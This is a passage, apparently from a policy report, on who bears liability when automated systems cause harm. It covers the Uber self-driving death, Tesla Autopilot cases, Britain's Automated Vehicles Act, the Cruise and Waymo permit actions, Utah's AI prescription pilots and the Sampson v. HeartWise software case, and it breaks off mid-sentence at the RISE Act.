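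Kentucky is a better comparison. If fear of prosecution keeps nurses from reporting errors, reports there should have risen after the state changed its law in March 2024, compared with reports in neighbouring states, which had not changed theirs at the time. Researchers would also need to know how many Kentucky nurses had heard of the change.

### Health workers and AI tools

As of December 2026, no prosecution of a health worker over the use of an AI tool was widely known, though one may have gone unnoticed because a homicide or neglect charge need not mention the software involved. Prosecutors charged Vaught under general criminal laws, which would apply equally to a nurse who gave a fatal dose that an AI tool had recommended. Drivers have faced criminal charges over crashes in which an automated system was steering.

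## Automated driving: from prosecuting the driver to holding the company responsible

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. Prosecutors charged only Rafaela Vasquez, who sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed. She could go to prison, but she had no professional licence to lose because the job required only an ordinary driver's licence.

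### The last six seconds

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the timeline, drawing on the car's data. The car was travelling at 44 mph when its radar first detected Herzberg. After that, the software relied mainly on lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | What the software took Herzberg for | What it expected or did |
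|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | An unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | A vehicle | Standing still, then moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | A vehicle and an unknown object, by turns | Alternated between the same two predictions |
| 2.6 | A bicycle | Standing still, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | An unknown object | Partly in the car's lane, so it planned to steer around her |
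| 1.2 | A bicycle | Fully in the car's path, but it held off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | A bicycle | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gently |

Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's past positions, so it could not detect that Herzberg was crossing the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

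Uber had also restricted emergency braking because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The software waited one second before braking hard, so that it could check the hazard or the driver could take over. It did not warn the driver when that second began. Once the second had passed, it braked hard only if doing so could prevent the collision altogether.

The one-second wait probably mattered less than the late recognition. Uber had limited how quickly the braking force could build up, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum the software allowed, and only 1.2 seconds remained before impact. By a rough calculation, the car would have hit Herzberg at 30 to 35 mph even if it had started braking at once. It actually hit her at 39 mph.

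The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements and found that its system would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulations assumed perfect sensors. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and kept Volvo's system on, so the conflict had been fixable.

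### What the test driver was doing

Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. The final time was about six seconds before the impact, and she looked up one second before it.

The driver had enough time to stop. Herzberg was about 350 feet away when the radar detected her, with nothing blocking the view. At the braking rate Tempe police estimated for the car on that road, a driver who took 1.5 seconds to react would have stopped within about 170 feet. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

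The agency also blamed Uber's management. People who supervise a machine that rarely fails tend to stop watching it, which safety researchers call automation complacency. Uber's cars had already driven that route about 50,000 times, and Vasquez had completed it 73 times. In autumn 2017 Uber cut the number of employees in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars. A camera filmed the driver, but Uber seldom checked the video. It still caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, and it dismissed nine of them. Test drivers therefore already risked their jobs by using a phone, but they were unlikely to be caught.

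The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's weak risk assessment and supervision, Arizona's lax oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

### The case against Vasquez and the end of Uber's programme

The local prosecutor had worked with Uber before, so another Arizona county reviewed the case. That county's attorney, Sheila Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company but gave no reasons. She sent the file back and recommended an expert analysis of what the driver should have seen. Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family.

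Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), she pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program on a company phone, and that Uber had made a crash inevitable by leaving her alone in the car. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, from the Arizona State Law Journal, questions whether anyone in her position can reasonably be expected to respond instantly.

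Vasquez fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone better than the Vanderbilt nurse does, because Uber had chosen the software, switched off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking and removed the second operator from the car. But Vasquez did not need to react instantly, since Herzberg was in view for more than five seconds.

Uber stopped road testing in every city the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its testing a week later. Uber closed its Tempe operation in May and resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph and with two employees in each car. In December 2020 it sold the division to Aurora, a self-driving start-up. Chapman and Hull (2020), in *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora*, reported that the unit was spending about $500 million a year and that investors had been privately urging Uber to reconsider. They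 listed the death as one of several setbacks, along with a lawsuit from its rival Waymo and the industry's slow progress.

The charge against Vasquez came two and a half years after the crash and only three months before the sale, so it cannot explain why Uber cut back in 2018. NHPR reported that the death itself forced other companies to slow down too. The slowdown did not last long in Arizona, where Waymo opened a paid taxi service in the Phoenix suburbs before the end of 2018.

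### Two crashes with Tesla's Autopilot

Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise it constantly. Unlike Vasquez, drivers using it had chosen the car themselves. Kevin Aziz Riad, who drove for a limousine service, was using Autopilot in December 2019 when his Tesla left a freeway near Los Angeles at 74 mph, ran a red light and hit a Honda Civic. Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez died at the scene.

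Fortune's *Tesla driver who killed 2 people while using autopilot must pay $23,000* (2023) describes the case against the driver, Riad, as probably the first American felony prosecution of a motorist using a partly automated system. Riad pleaded no contest to two counts of vehicular manslaughter and faced more than seven years in prison. In June 2023 a judge gave him two years of probation, including 90 days of house arrest, according to CarAdvice's *US driver in Tesla ‘Autopilot’ crash which killed two motorists avoids jail*. He later had to pay the families about $23,000.

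Experts quoted by Carrier Management (2023) saw the charges as a warning to drivers not to rely on such systems. Nobody has measured whether drivers paid more attention as a result. A driver who looks away at 74 mph is already risking his own life, so a small chance of prosecution adds little deterrence.

On the day the court ordered Riad to pay, Tesla recalled more than two million cars to update the software that checks whether drivers are paying attention. The recall followed a two-year federal investigation. A lawyer for one of the families said limiting Autopilot to controlled-access highways would probably have prevented the crash, because it happened on a local street.

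The same idea was central to a lawsuit over a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it while his Tesla went through an intersection at about 62 mph. The car hit an SUV parked off the road, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee settled with the plaintiffs, and the case against Tesla went to trial.

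In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, as Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports. Tesla owes only its own share of the compensation, so the jury must have valued the losses at about $129 million in all. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* gives the breakdown:

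| Award against Tesla | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation to Benavides's estate | $19.5 million |
| Compensation to Angulo | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million |
| Total | $242.6 million |

Tesla had reportedly turned down a $60 million settlement. Insurance Journal reported that in February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the case was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026).

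The plaintiffs argued that the car should have blocked the use of Autopilot on that kind of road, used a camera to check that the driver was watching, and braked automatically for hazards outside the lane. In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), business groups supporting Tesla object that these features were not standard in 2019, that braking for hazards off the road could cause false stops, and that McGee had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator. They warn that manufacturers will drop safety technology if adding one feature exposes them to lawsuits for leaving out others.

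Their point about the accelerator is strong, because a driver who overrides the system has taken over some of the driving. Their point about what was available is weaker, because General Motors had been selling a system since 2017 that worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to watch the driver's eyes, although most cars lacked this technology.

The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to throw out the $243 million judgment against Tesla, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would reduce the total to about $170 million. Even the full $243 million is less than Tesla's average daily revenue in 2025, when its revenue for the year was about $95 billion. The award will put pressure on Tesla to change its designs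 mainly if other juries make similar awards.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024

In these cases, courts had to divide the blame after a crash under laws written for human drivers. Britain's Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 to try to settle who would be responsible before crashes happened.

Under the Act, the government must authorise a car before it can legally drive itself. The car must be able to travel safely and lawfully without anyone controlling it or watching the road in order to step in. The government must also publish safety principles designed to make authorised cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

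Every authorised car needs an authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or the software developer. This company must be of good repute, have enough money, and make sure that the car continues to pass the test. It cannot transfer that last duty to the person in the driving seat.

While the car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge" and commits no offence, such as speeding or dangerous driving, because of the way it drives. She must still be fit to drive, have insurance and make sure children wear seat belts. The car may signal her to take over, but it must give her enough time to do so. Once that time runs out, she is responsible for the driving again.

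A driverless service whose cars carry only passengers needs a licensed operator, which is responsible for overseeing the journey. Taxi and bus services can also apply for a special permit, but they need the consent of local licensing authorities.

Companies must share safety data with the regulator and nominate an individual who is answerable for it. A company that withholds safety information or gives false information commits a crime. The nominated individual can also be guilty, but has a defence if they took reasonable precautions. The maximum sentence is longer if someone then dies or is seriously injured.

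If an authorised car does something that would be an offence for a human driver, the regulator can fine the company, or order it to fix the fault or compensate those affected. It can also suspend the authorisation. Independent inspectors investigate incidents to find causes without assigning blame, as the US National Transportation Safety Board does.

Companies may not describe a car as self-driving unless it is authorised, and they may not advertise a car in a way that confuses drivers about whether they need to watch the road.

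Most of the Act still needs detailed regulations. In June 2025 the Department for Transport set the second half of 2027 as its target for full implementation, with small pilots of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026.

Vasquez, Riad and McGee would have remained liable as drivers under the Act, because neither a test car with a person watching the road nor a car on Autopilot is driving itself by the Act's definition. The Act gives immunity only once the company has convinced the regulator that nobody needs to watch. Developers who want their customers to have that immunity must therefore first take on the liability and prove the car's safety.

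The offences aimed at managers create personal liability similar to a professional's, but that liability depends on whether the manager was honest. A manager who disclosed everything about a badly designed car would not be guilty of withholding information, although the company could still lose its authorisation.

### California's notices, and Waymo's record

California police used to have nobody to ticket when they stopped a driverless car for a traffic violation. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno pulled over a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn and could only report the violation to the company. Under a state law that took effect in July 2026, an officer can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. The manufacturer must report the notice to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which grants permits for driverless cars. The notice is enforced through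 the DMV's power to restrict permits rather than through a fine.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, is by far the largest operator affected. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reports that it provides more than half a million rides a week. Waymo's own analysis of over 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. The company opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, so most of those miles were on slower roads.

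On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt. It then paused its freeway rides nationwide but continued to run on city streets.

### Three suspensions compared

The DMV had used its power more drastically against Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information.

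| Company | What prompted the suspension | What the state did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | A pedestrian's death | Arizona suspended testing after eight days | Uber had already stopped, and later restarted elsewhere on a small scale |
| Cruise, 2023 | A badly injured pedestrian and a dispute over what Cruise had disclosed | California suspended driverless permits after 22 days | Cruise paused nationwide and lost its chief executive, and General Motors stopped funding its taxis in December 2024 |
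| Waymo, 2026 | Cars entering a closed part of a freeway | California barred it from freeways | Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide but kept its city service |

In the Cruise and Waymo cases, the state's order stopped cars from running on roads where they had carried passengers the day before. No prosecution of a driver has done this, partly because a permit binds the company, which decides how many cars to put on the road. Regulators can also act within weeks and limit the order to the type of road where the problem arose.

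The evidence that permits prevent harm is weaker. Two of the three suspensions came after someone had died or been seriously injured. Uber did not need a permit in Arizona when it began testing there, and the NTSB found that more than a year after Herzberg's death the state still had no process for reviewing applications. General Motors also had commercial reasons to abandon Cruise, on which it had spent more than $10 billion.

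Company liability alone has been a weaker brake. Uber settled with Herzberg's family and resumed testing nine months later. The jury found against Tesla six years after the Key Largo crash, and Autopilot stayed in use throughout. Liability probably has more effect on a company's internal decisions, which outsiders rarely see.

A suspension that is too broad can also lead to deaths. If Waymo's figures are right, passengers who switch to cars driven by people face a higher risk of injury. This is a reason to prefer limited orders, such as the one covering freeways, where Waymo has less evidence of its safety.

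A regulator needs accurate information from the company to impose a limited order. In November 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report about the dragging with federal investigators, and it paid a $500,000 fine. Prosecutors charged no individual. Under the British Act, the person Cruise had nominated to answer for its safety data could also have faced a criminal charge.

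## Utah's AI prescription renewals: waiving the licensing rules

Utah has also moved responsibility from a person to a company, this time in medicine. In January 2026 the state let software from the company Doctronic begin renewing prescriptions, a task that Utah law reserves for licensed professionals. To allow this, the state's licensing regulator agreed not to enforce some of its own rules. The pilot can therefore show how much professional rules still limit automation after a regulator deliberately relaxes some of them.

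### What the regulator gave up

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office can waive a state rule for one company for a limited time, but only if the agency that regulates the profession also signs. For Doctronic, that agency was the Division of Professional Licensing. The parties signed a 12-month agreement in October 2025, and the state announced it on 6 January 2026, when the system was live.

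The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains a waiver for the company and another for its prescribers. The state's licensing division will not act against Doctronic for practising without a licence, as long as the AI only renews prescriptions in the agreed way. It will also not discipline doctors for unprofessional conduct merely because their names are on the AI's prescriptions, provided they have no direct contact with the patient or other clinicians.

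The second waiver covers a doctor who only lends her name. A doctor who reviews a renewal before it goes out does more than that, so she probably still risks her licence if she approves something dangerous. The waiver would matter most later, when the AI sends renewals by itself and a doctor's name still appears on each one. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the licensing standards for these doctors are "untouched". That seems to conflict with the signed text, and the office's list of changes to the contract does not include this clause.

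Anyone harmed can still sue Doctronic or the doctor, and Doctronic has to cover any claims against the state. According to the office, companies in the programme must either carry malpractice insurance that explicitly covers the AI or insure themselves. The agreement Doctronic signed doesn't include this requirement, but Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) reports that the company says it has the first malpractice policy of this kind anywhere.

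These terms remove most of a named prescriber's personal reasons to check the AI, because an insurer may pay any damages and the state has promised not to act against her licence. Utah relies instead on compulsory review by doctors.

### How the AI renews a prescription

A patient proves her identity online and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software then looks her up on Surescripts, a national network of prescription records, to see whether a doctor has since changed the dose. It asks why she takes the drug and whether it is working, and it asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and laboratory tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days.

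The AI may not start a new drug or change a dose. It must refer the patient to a doctor if the records conflict, the case is complicated or the patient may be having a complication. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see which renewals came from the AI. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician.

The original list had 192 drugs, including blood pressure pills, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. The list excludes controlled substances, injections and short courses of antibiotics. The office later removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and butalbital, a barbiturate in some headache pills.

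Doctors' supervision is meant to decrease in three phases. In the first, a doctor reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second, the agreement lets the AI send renewals directly for the next 1,000 patients, and a doctor reviews each one afterwards. In the third, doctors review only 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Under the original agreement, the first phase covered 250 patients. The office now requires each group of drugs to reach 250 prescriptions separately, and the office must approve the move to the second phase. The agreement lists nine classes of drugs. If those are the groups, they would need at least 2,250 prescriptions in total, and a rarely used class, such as eye drugs, could stay under full review for a long time.

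That is a sensible change, but 250 cases is a small sample for detecting rare dangers. If doctors found no dangerous renewal among 250, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 80. Monthly sampling is an even weaker check. Suppose the AI handled 10,000 renewals a month and ten of them were dangerous. A 10% sample would miss all ten about a third of the time, and a 5% sample would do so about 60% of the time.

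### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results for the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a doctor. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as laboratory results, and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two accepted the renewal in 97% of cases.

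The table applies these rates to 1,000 requests.

| What the AI did | What the doctors thought | Requests per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | The first doctor agreed | 655 |
| Recommended renewal | The first wanted more information, the second would have renewed | 43 |
| Recommended renewal | Neither would have renewed on the information available | 22 |
| Escalated | The doctor agreed that it should | 193 |
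| Escalated | The doctor thought it too cautious | 87 |

Nobody appears to have published the actual number of cases, although Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. Without that number, the percentages are hard to interpret. If there were 250 requests, the 91% would be based on 180 renewals and could be off by about four points either way through chance alone. The 22 in the table would be five or six real patients.

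The study's design is a bigger problem than its size. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each renewal on what the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss a problem that the AI had failed to ask about. They also saw the AI's recommendation, which may have swayed them, since the radiologists in Bernstein's experiment mostly went along with false flags they believed came from an AI. The 97% agreement rate is also flattering because a second doctor looked only at the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second opinion could raise the rate but never lower it.

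The pilot's data also include no comparison with ordinary renewals. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) points out that in many practices a covering doctor approves a queue of requests with little individual review. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of many drugs without asking a doctor. If these are the real alternatives, the AI's long list of questions may be an improvement, but the data cannot show whether it is.

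After about three months, the office's status report, the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, recorded no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the risk from its disagreements with doctors as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers found weaknesses that someone deliberately misusing the system might exploit. The office acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefit yet, and it has since begun an independent evaluation.

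The company has a strong commercial reason to move beyond the first phase. Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026) quotes the founders' argument that an AI consultation costing a few dollars today will cost pennies within a few years. The company cannot make that saving while a doctor reads every case.

### The medical board asks for a suspension

Doctronic's proposal, which is part of the agreement, described the pilot as a chance for the state medical board to learn and promised to share results with it. But the board learned of the agreement only after the system was in use. On 20 April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the pilot immediately, with 11 of its 14 members signing. It argued that every renewal requires a clinician to reassess the patient, and that people who keep refilling prescriptions without reassessment may stay on the wrong treatment for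 months or years.

The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of the licensing division and the AI office replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. They reminded members that the board is advisory and complained that members should have agreed on the letter at a public meeting. They also invited the board to review the data and comment on future proposals.

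The state's main argument was sound for the first phase, but the board was mostly worried about what would follow. In its memorandum of 6 May, written two weeks later, the office conceded part of the board's case, acknowledging that a patient's past test results matter most in the ongoing treatment of chronic disease and that the AI could not reliably access them. Critics wanted Doctronic to obtain every patient's full medical record or arrange a free video appointment. The office preferred to have the company recommend these steps and record why patients declined, because about 22% of Utah adults have no regular primary care provider and might be excluded if the steps were required.

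The memorandum is also inconsistent about laboratory monitoring. It argues that full records matter less because the list already excludes drugs that need routine monitoring, but it proposes that patients on blood thinners such as apixaban have current laboratory results on file, a 30-day first supply and a doctor's visit at about 90 days. It also proposes a blood test for patients taking chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, and limits on renewing steroids. Members of the medical and pharmacy boards had publicly raised concerns about these drugs.

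Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, had criticised the pilot in *JAMA Health Forum* in March. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) summarises her objections, which included the lack of any plan for independent evaluation and terms of service that disclaimed liability. The office found that Doctronic's terms denied any liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. It proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot. The office says companies in the programme may no longer broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

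The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, wrote to the board on 25 June, urging it to oppose any move to autonomous renewals until independent evidence showed that they were safe and effective. It said a high rate of agreement with reviewers was not enough, because the AI might still miss important problems or wrongly refuse some patients. It also worried that doctors would trust the software too readily, and that nobody had settled who would be responsible for an injury.

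By then the state had started to make concessions. The office formed a working group with the board. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the board, lists outside checks on the company's data and changes to its terms among the improvements. It also lists Mello as a member of the state's advisory group. In the slides, the state asks the board to help assess about 40 new proposals. In October the state announced partnerships with third-party evaluators, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Commerce News & Announcements*.

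The first phase was still under way ten months after launch. Tanner (2026), in *States split on regulating AI in medicine*, reported on 4 November that a licensed practitioner still authorised every request.

### First prescriptions for acne

On 5 October 2026 Utah went beyond renewals and approved an AI that writes new prescriptions. Nolla Health's app, which costs $4.99 a month, scans the patient's face, scores the severity of the acne and recommends one of eight creams or other skin treatments.

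News reports gave opposite accounts of the doctors' role. TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026) announced prescriptions "without direct human oversight" in its headline, whereas KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reported that doctors must still review every case. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), signed with Nolla, lets the company use its AI only as its approved plan allows. According to the office's public description of that plan, two Utah doctors must at first independently approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy. TechSpot's article explains that this stage covers the first 100 prescriptions. For the next 400 patients, the AI sends the prescription itself and a doctor reviews it in the weekly check. After that, doctors check at least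 10% a month.

KLIF's version is therefore right for the early patients, and TechSpot's headline describes a later stage that Nolla must qualify for. To leave the first stage, the AI must agree with the doctors at least 95% of the time and never miss a condition that should have stopped it. Doctronic's 91% would have fallen below that threshold, although the tasks differ.

The office limited the possible harm by choosing a mild disease and drugs applied to the skin. Nolla may not treat anyone under 18, anyone pregnant or breastfeeding, or anyone with severe acne, and it may not prescribe pills. The company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and doctors then go back to approving every prescription in advance, which is a much quicker remedy than a malpractice suit.

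The Doctronic agreement preserves the legal remedies of anyone the AI harms, but the equivalent clause for Nolla refers to a person who is "physically harmed". That wording might leave more room for argument over other harms, such as a breach of privacy. The office maintains that patients keep all their usual remedies.

### Should a company or a task get the licence?

Both pilots are temporary, so Utah will have to decide on permanent rules. One option in the state's slides is modelled on a doctor's career. The federal Food and Drug Administration would assess the AI's training, the state would supervise a "digital residency", and the licensing division would then police it. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, has also called for a licensing framework, arguing that medicine standardised its training to protect patients from unproven practitioners (TechTarget's *Physicians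 mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*).

The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, proposes licensing the company that provides the AI. *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), an article by the doctor Azra Bihorac in Nonalgorithmic, describes the latest version of the institute's model bill, published in September. Under the bill, a company could diagnose, treat and prescribe through AI with no human supervising each case. It would hold a provisional licence for two years, and a full one once its AI did at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". If the state did not decide on an application within 90 days, the company would automatically receive the provisional licence based on its own sworn statement.

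The bill would leave the medical profession little power to object. Other licensing boards could not restrict reliance on the AI, and any rule that materially narrowed what the AI may do would need approval from two thirds of an advisory board appointed by the governor. The company's medical director would not be automatically liable for the AI's output, and the bill would cap damages for pain and suffering against companies in a pilot programme. Legislators introduced earlier versions in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, but neither passed.

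On 13 October, the American Medical Association proposed a narrower framework that would authorise an AI system to perform a defined clinical function, on the principle that authority is "earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". A footnote specifies that this is not a licence to practise medicine. A liability brief followed two weeks later.

Under the AMA's approach, a company that had shown its AI could safely renew blood pressure pills would need new evidence before the AI could renew blood thinners. Under the Cicero bill, the company would be a healthcare provider, and it would be up to the state to restrict it. Utah's practice so far is closer to the AMA's approach, because each agreement covers one product and a defined task.

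The Cicero approach has one advantage, which is that the software company would hold a licence it could lose. But a licence is a useful threat only if a regulator can withhold it when evidence is missing, and automatic approval after 90 days weakens that power. The medical association also has a financial interest, since its members' incomes depend partly on work that AI might take over. Its demand for evidence is still reasonable, because Doctronic's five months of data cannot yet show how the AI would perform alone.

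### Who slowed the AI down?

The law that reserves prescribing for licensed people was the strongest brake. Without a waiver, Doctronic's AI could not lawfully have renewed prescriptions by itself, however careful or well insured the company was. The state wanted to test an exception because the law bars even a trustworthy AI from prescribing.

After the waiver, the profession slowed the AI mainly through its board and its associations. The board did not get the suspension it asked for, but the office then withdrew a drug that members of the medical and pharmacy boards had criticised, set the 250-case test for each drug group, brought in outside evaluators and gave the board a role in reviewing new proposals. Some of this might have happened anyway. The October 2025 agreement already required doctors to approve every renewal at first, and the pilot may have stayed in that phase because too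 few patients used it. Without the number of cases, outsiders can't tell whether that was the reason.

There is little sign that personal liability slowed the pilot. Doctronic found doctors to review its cases and says it found an insurer for its AI, and no lawsuit over a renewal was publicly known by December 2026. Mello told Marketplace that courts have not worked out the company's liability, mostly because nobody has asked them to. When critics raised liability as an argument, the state told the company to stop disclaiming liability and the pilot continued.

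Officials were also free to ignore the board. They had signed the agreement without consulting the board and rejected its main request within a day. In a state that required the medical board's consent for such a waiver, the objection of 11 of the 14 members would have been enough to stop the pilot.

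## Moving liability between professionals and software vendors

Utah told Doctronic to stop disclaiming liability for its AI's mistakes, but most software vendors write their own liability terms. When a tool contributes to an injury, a court has to decide how to divide the loss between the vendor and the professional who used it. Legislators and trade groups in the United States and Europe now want to settle this by statute, but they disagree about who should pay.

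### A heart screen that came back normal

Joshua Sampson was 29 when he had his heart tested in August 2015 at a clinic in Albertville, Alabama. His father had died the previous December of a congenital defect of the right ventricle, and the family wanted to know who had inherited it. These facts come from the Supreme Court of Alabama's 2023 opinion in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* (Justia).

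Two family doctors, William Nixon and Jeffrey Saylor, owned the clinic, which licensed a screening programme from HeartWise, a company based in Texas. Its staff ran up to 31 tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose employees entered them into software that compared them with set protocols and marked each result normal or abnormal. No doctor at HeartWise reviewed the report before the company sent it to the clinic.

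Joshua's ultrasound result came back normal. According to his mother, a nurse practitioner told him in effect that he was healthy. He died 17 days later of an irregular heartbeat caused by hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a congenital disease of the heart muscle.

The clinic's technician took the measurements from the ultrasound images, and the vendor, HeartWise, apparently received only the numbers. Saylor testified that nobody had interpreted the images before Joshua died.

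Joshua's widow, Alicia, sued HeartWise, the clinic and the doctors. Her lawyers argued that HeartWise owed Joshua a duty of care because it knew that doctors would rely on its reports. The court agreed that a mistake in a report could foreseeably injure a patient, but it used the licence agreement to decide which mistakes were HeartWise's responsibility. Under the agreement, the clinic kept "final decision-making authority with respect to patient care", while HeartWise had to enter the data correctly and use accurate protocols. Alicia had instead accused HeartWise of misreading scans and failing to refer Joshua to a cardiologist, which were the doctors' responsibility.

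The widow's own experts also helped HeartWise. A cardiologist testified that the programme suited people in their 50s, that the clinic should never have used it on a man of 29, and that he was not criticising HeartWise. In this report's terms, the tool was unvalidated for that kind of patient. The widow's lawyers argued on appeal that the programme was badly designed, but the complaint had not made that claim and no expert supported it. Both sides accepted that HeartWise was not a healthcare provider under Alabama's malpractice law, so the court held that it could not be at fault for negligent medical care. All nine justices agreed that the negligence claim against it failed.

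The licence agreement explains only part of the outcome, though *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) attributes all of it to the agreement. The court revived a fraud claim over HeartWise's website, because a jury could find that its promises had helped persuade Joshua to go. One justice dissented, noting that Joshua had written on a clinic form that he heard about it from his sister. The court also revived the negligence claims against the clinic and the doctors, who had never asked the trial judge to dismiss them, and sent the case back. HeartWise still had to defend its advertising, and another patient with an expert willing to criticise the software's design might succeed where this family failed.

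### What a contract can shift

A vendor can limit its liability by contract in three ways. It can define its own job narrowly, as HeartWise did. It can add a disclaimer, in which the buyer accepts that the vendor does not guarantee accuracy or that it will pay damages only up to a cap. Or it can ask for an indemnity, a promise by the buyer to repay whatever the vendor loses in a lawsuit.

A disclaimer between vendor and hospital does not normally stop a patient from suing the vendor, because she did not sign it. The narrow job description still hurt the Sampsons' case, because the court used it to decide what HeartWise had undertaken to do. An indemnity does not affect the patient's rights, but it changes who ultimately pays. If the hospital has indemnified the vendor and she wins $400,000 from the vendor, the hospital reimburses it.

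The professional who uses the tool often has no part in these negotiations. A radiologist on contract at a hospital may never see the hospital's agreement with the software vendor. A doctor who owns her practice signs her own agreement. If it shifts the vendor's liability to her, she might have to pay the vendor's share herself, because malpractice policies commonly exclude liability assumed by contract.

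A large buyer can bargain for better terms, and some vendors offer indemnities. Customers with less bargaining power mostly accept the terms they are offered. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that the bank JPMorgan makes customers bear any losses its AI agent causes.

### The RISE Act: immunity in return for disclosure

In the United States, the proposal that would help vendors most is U.S. Congress' *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025. It would protect an AI developer from civil liability for its product's errors when a "learned professional", such as a licensed doctor, lawyer or engineer, uses the product to serve a client. The developer must meet these conditions:

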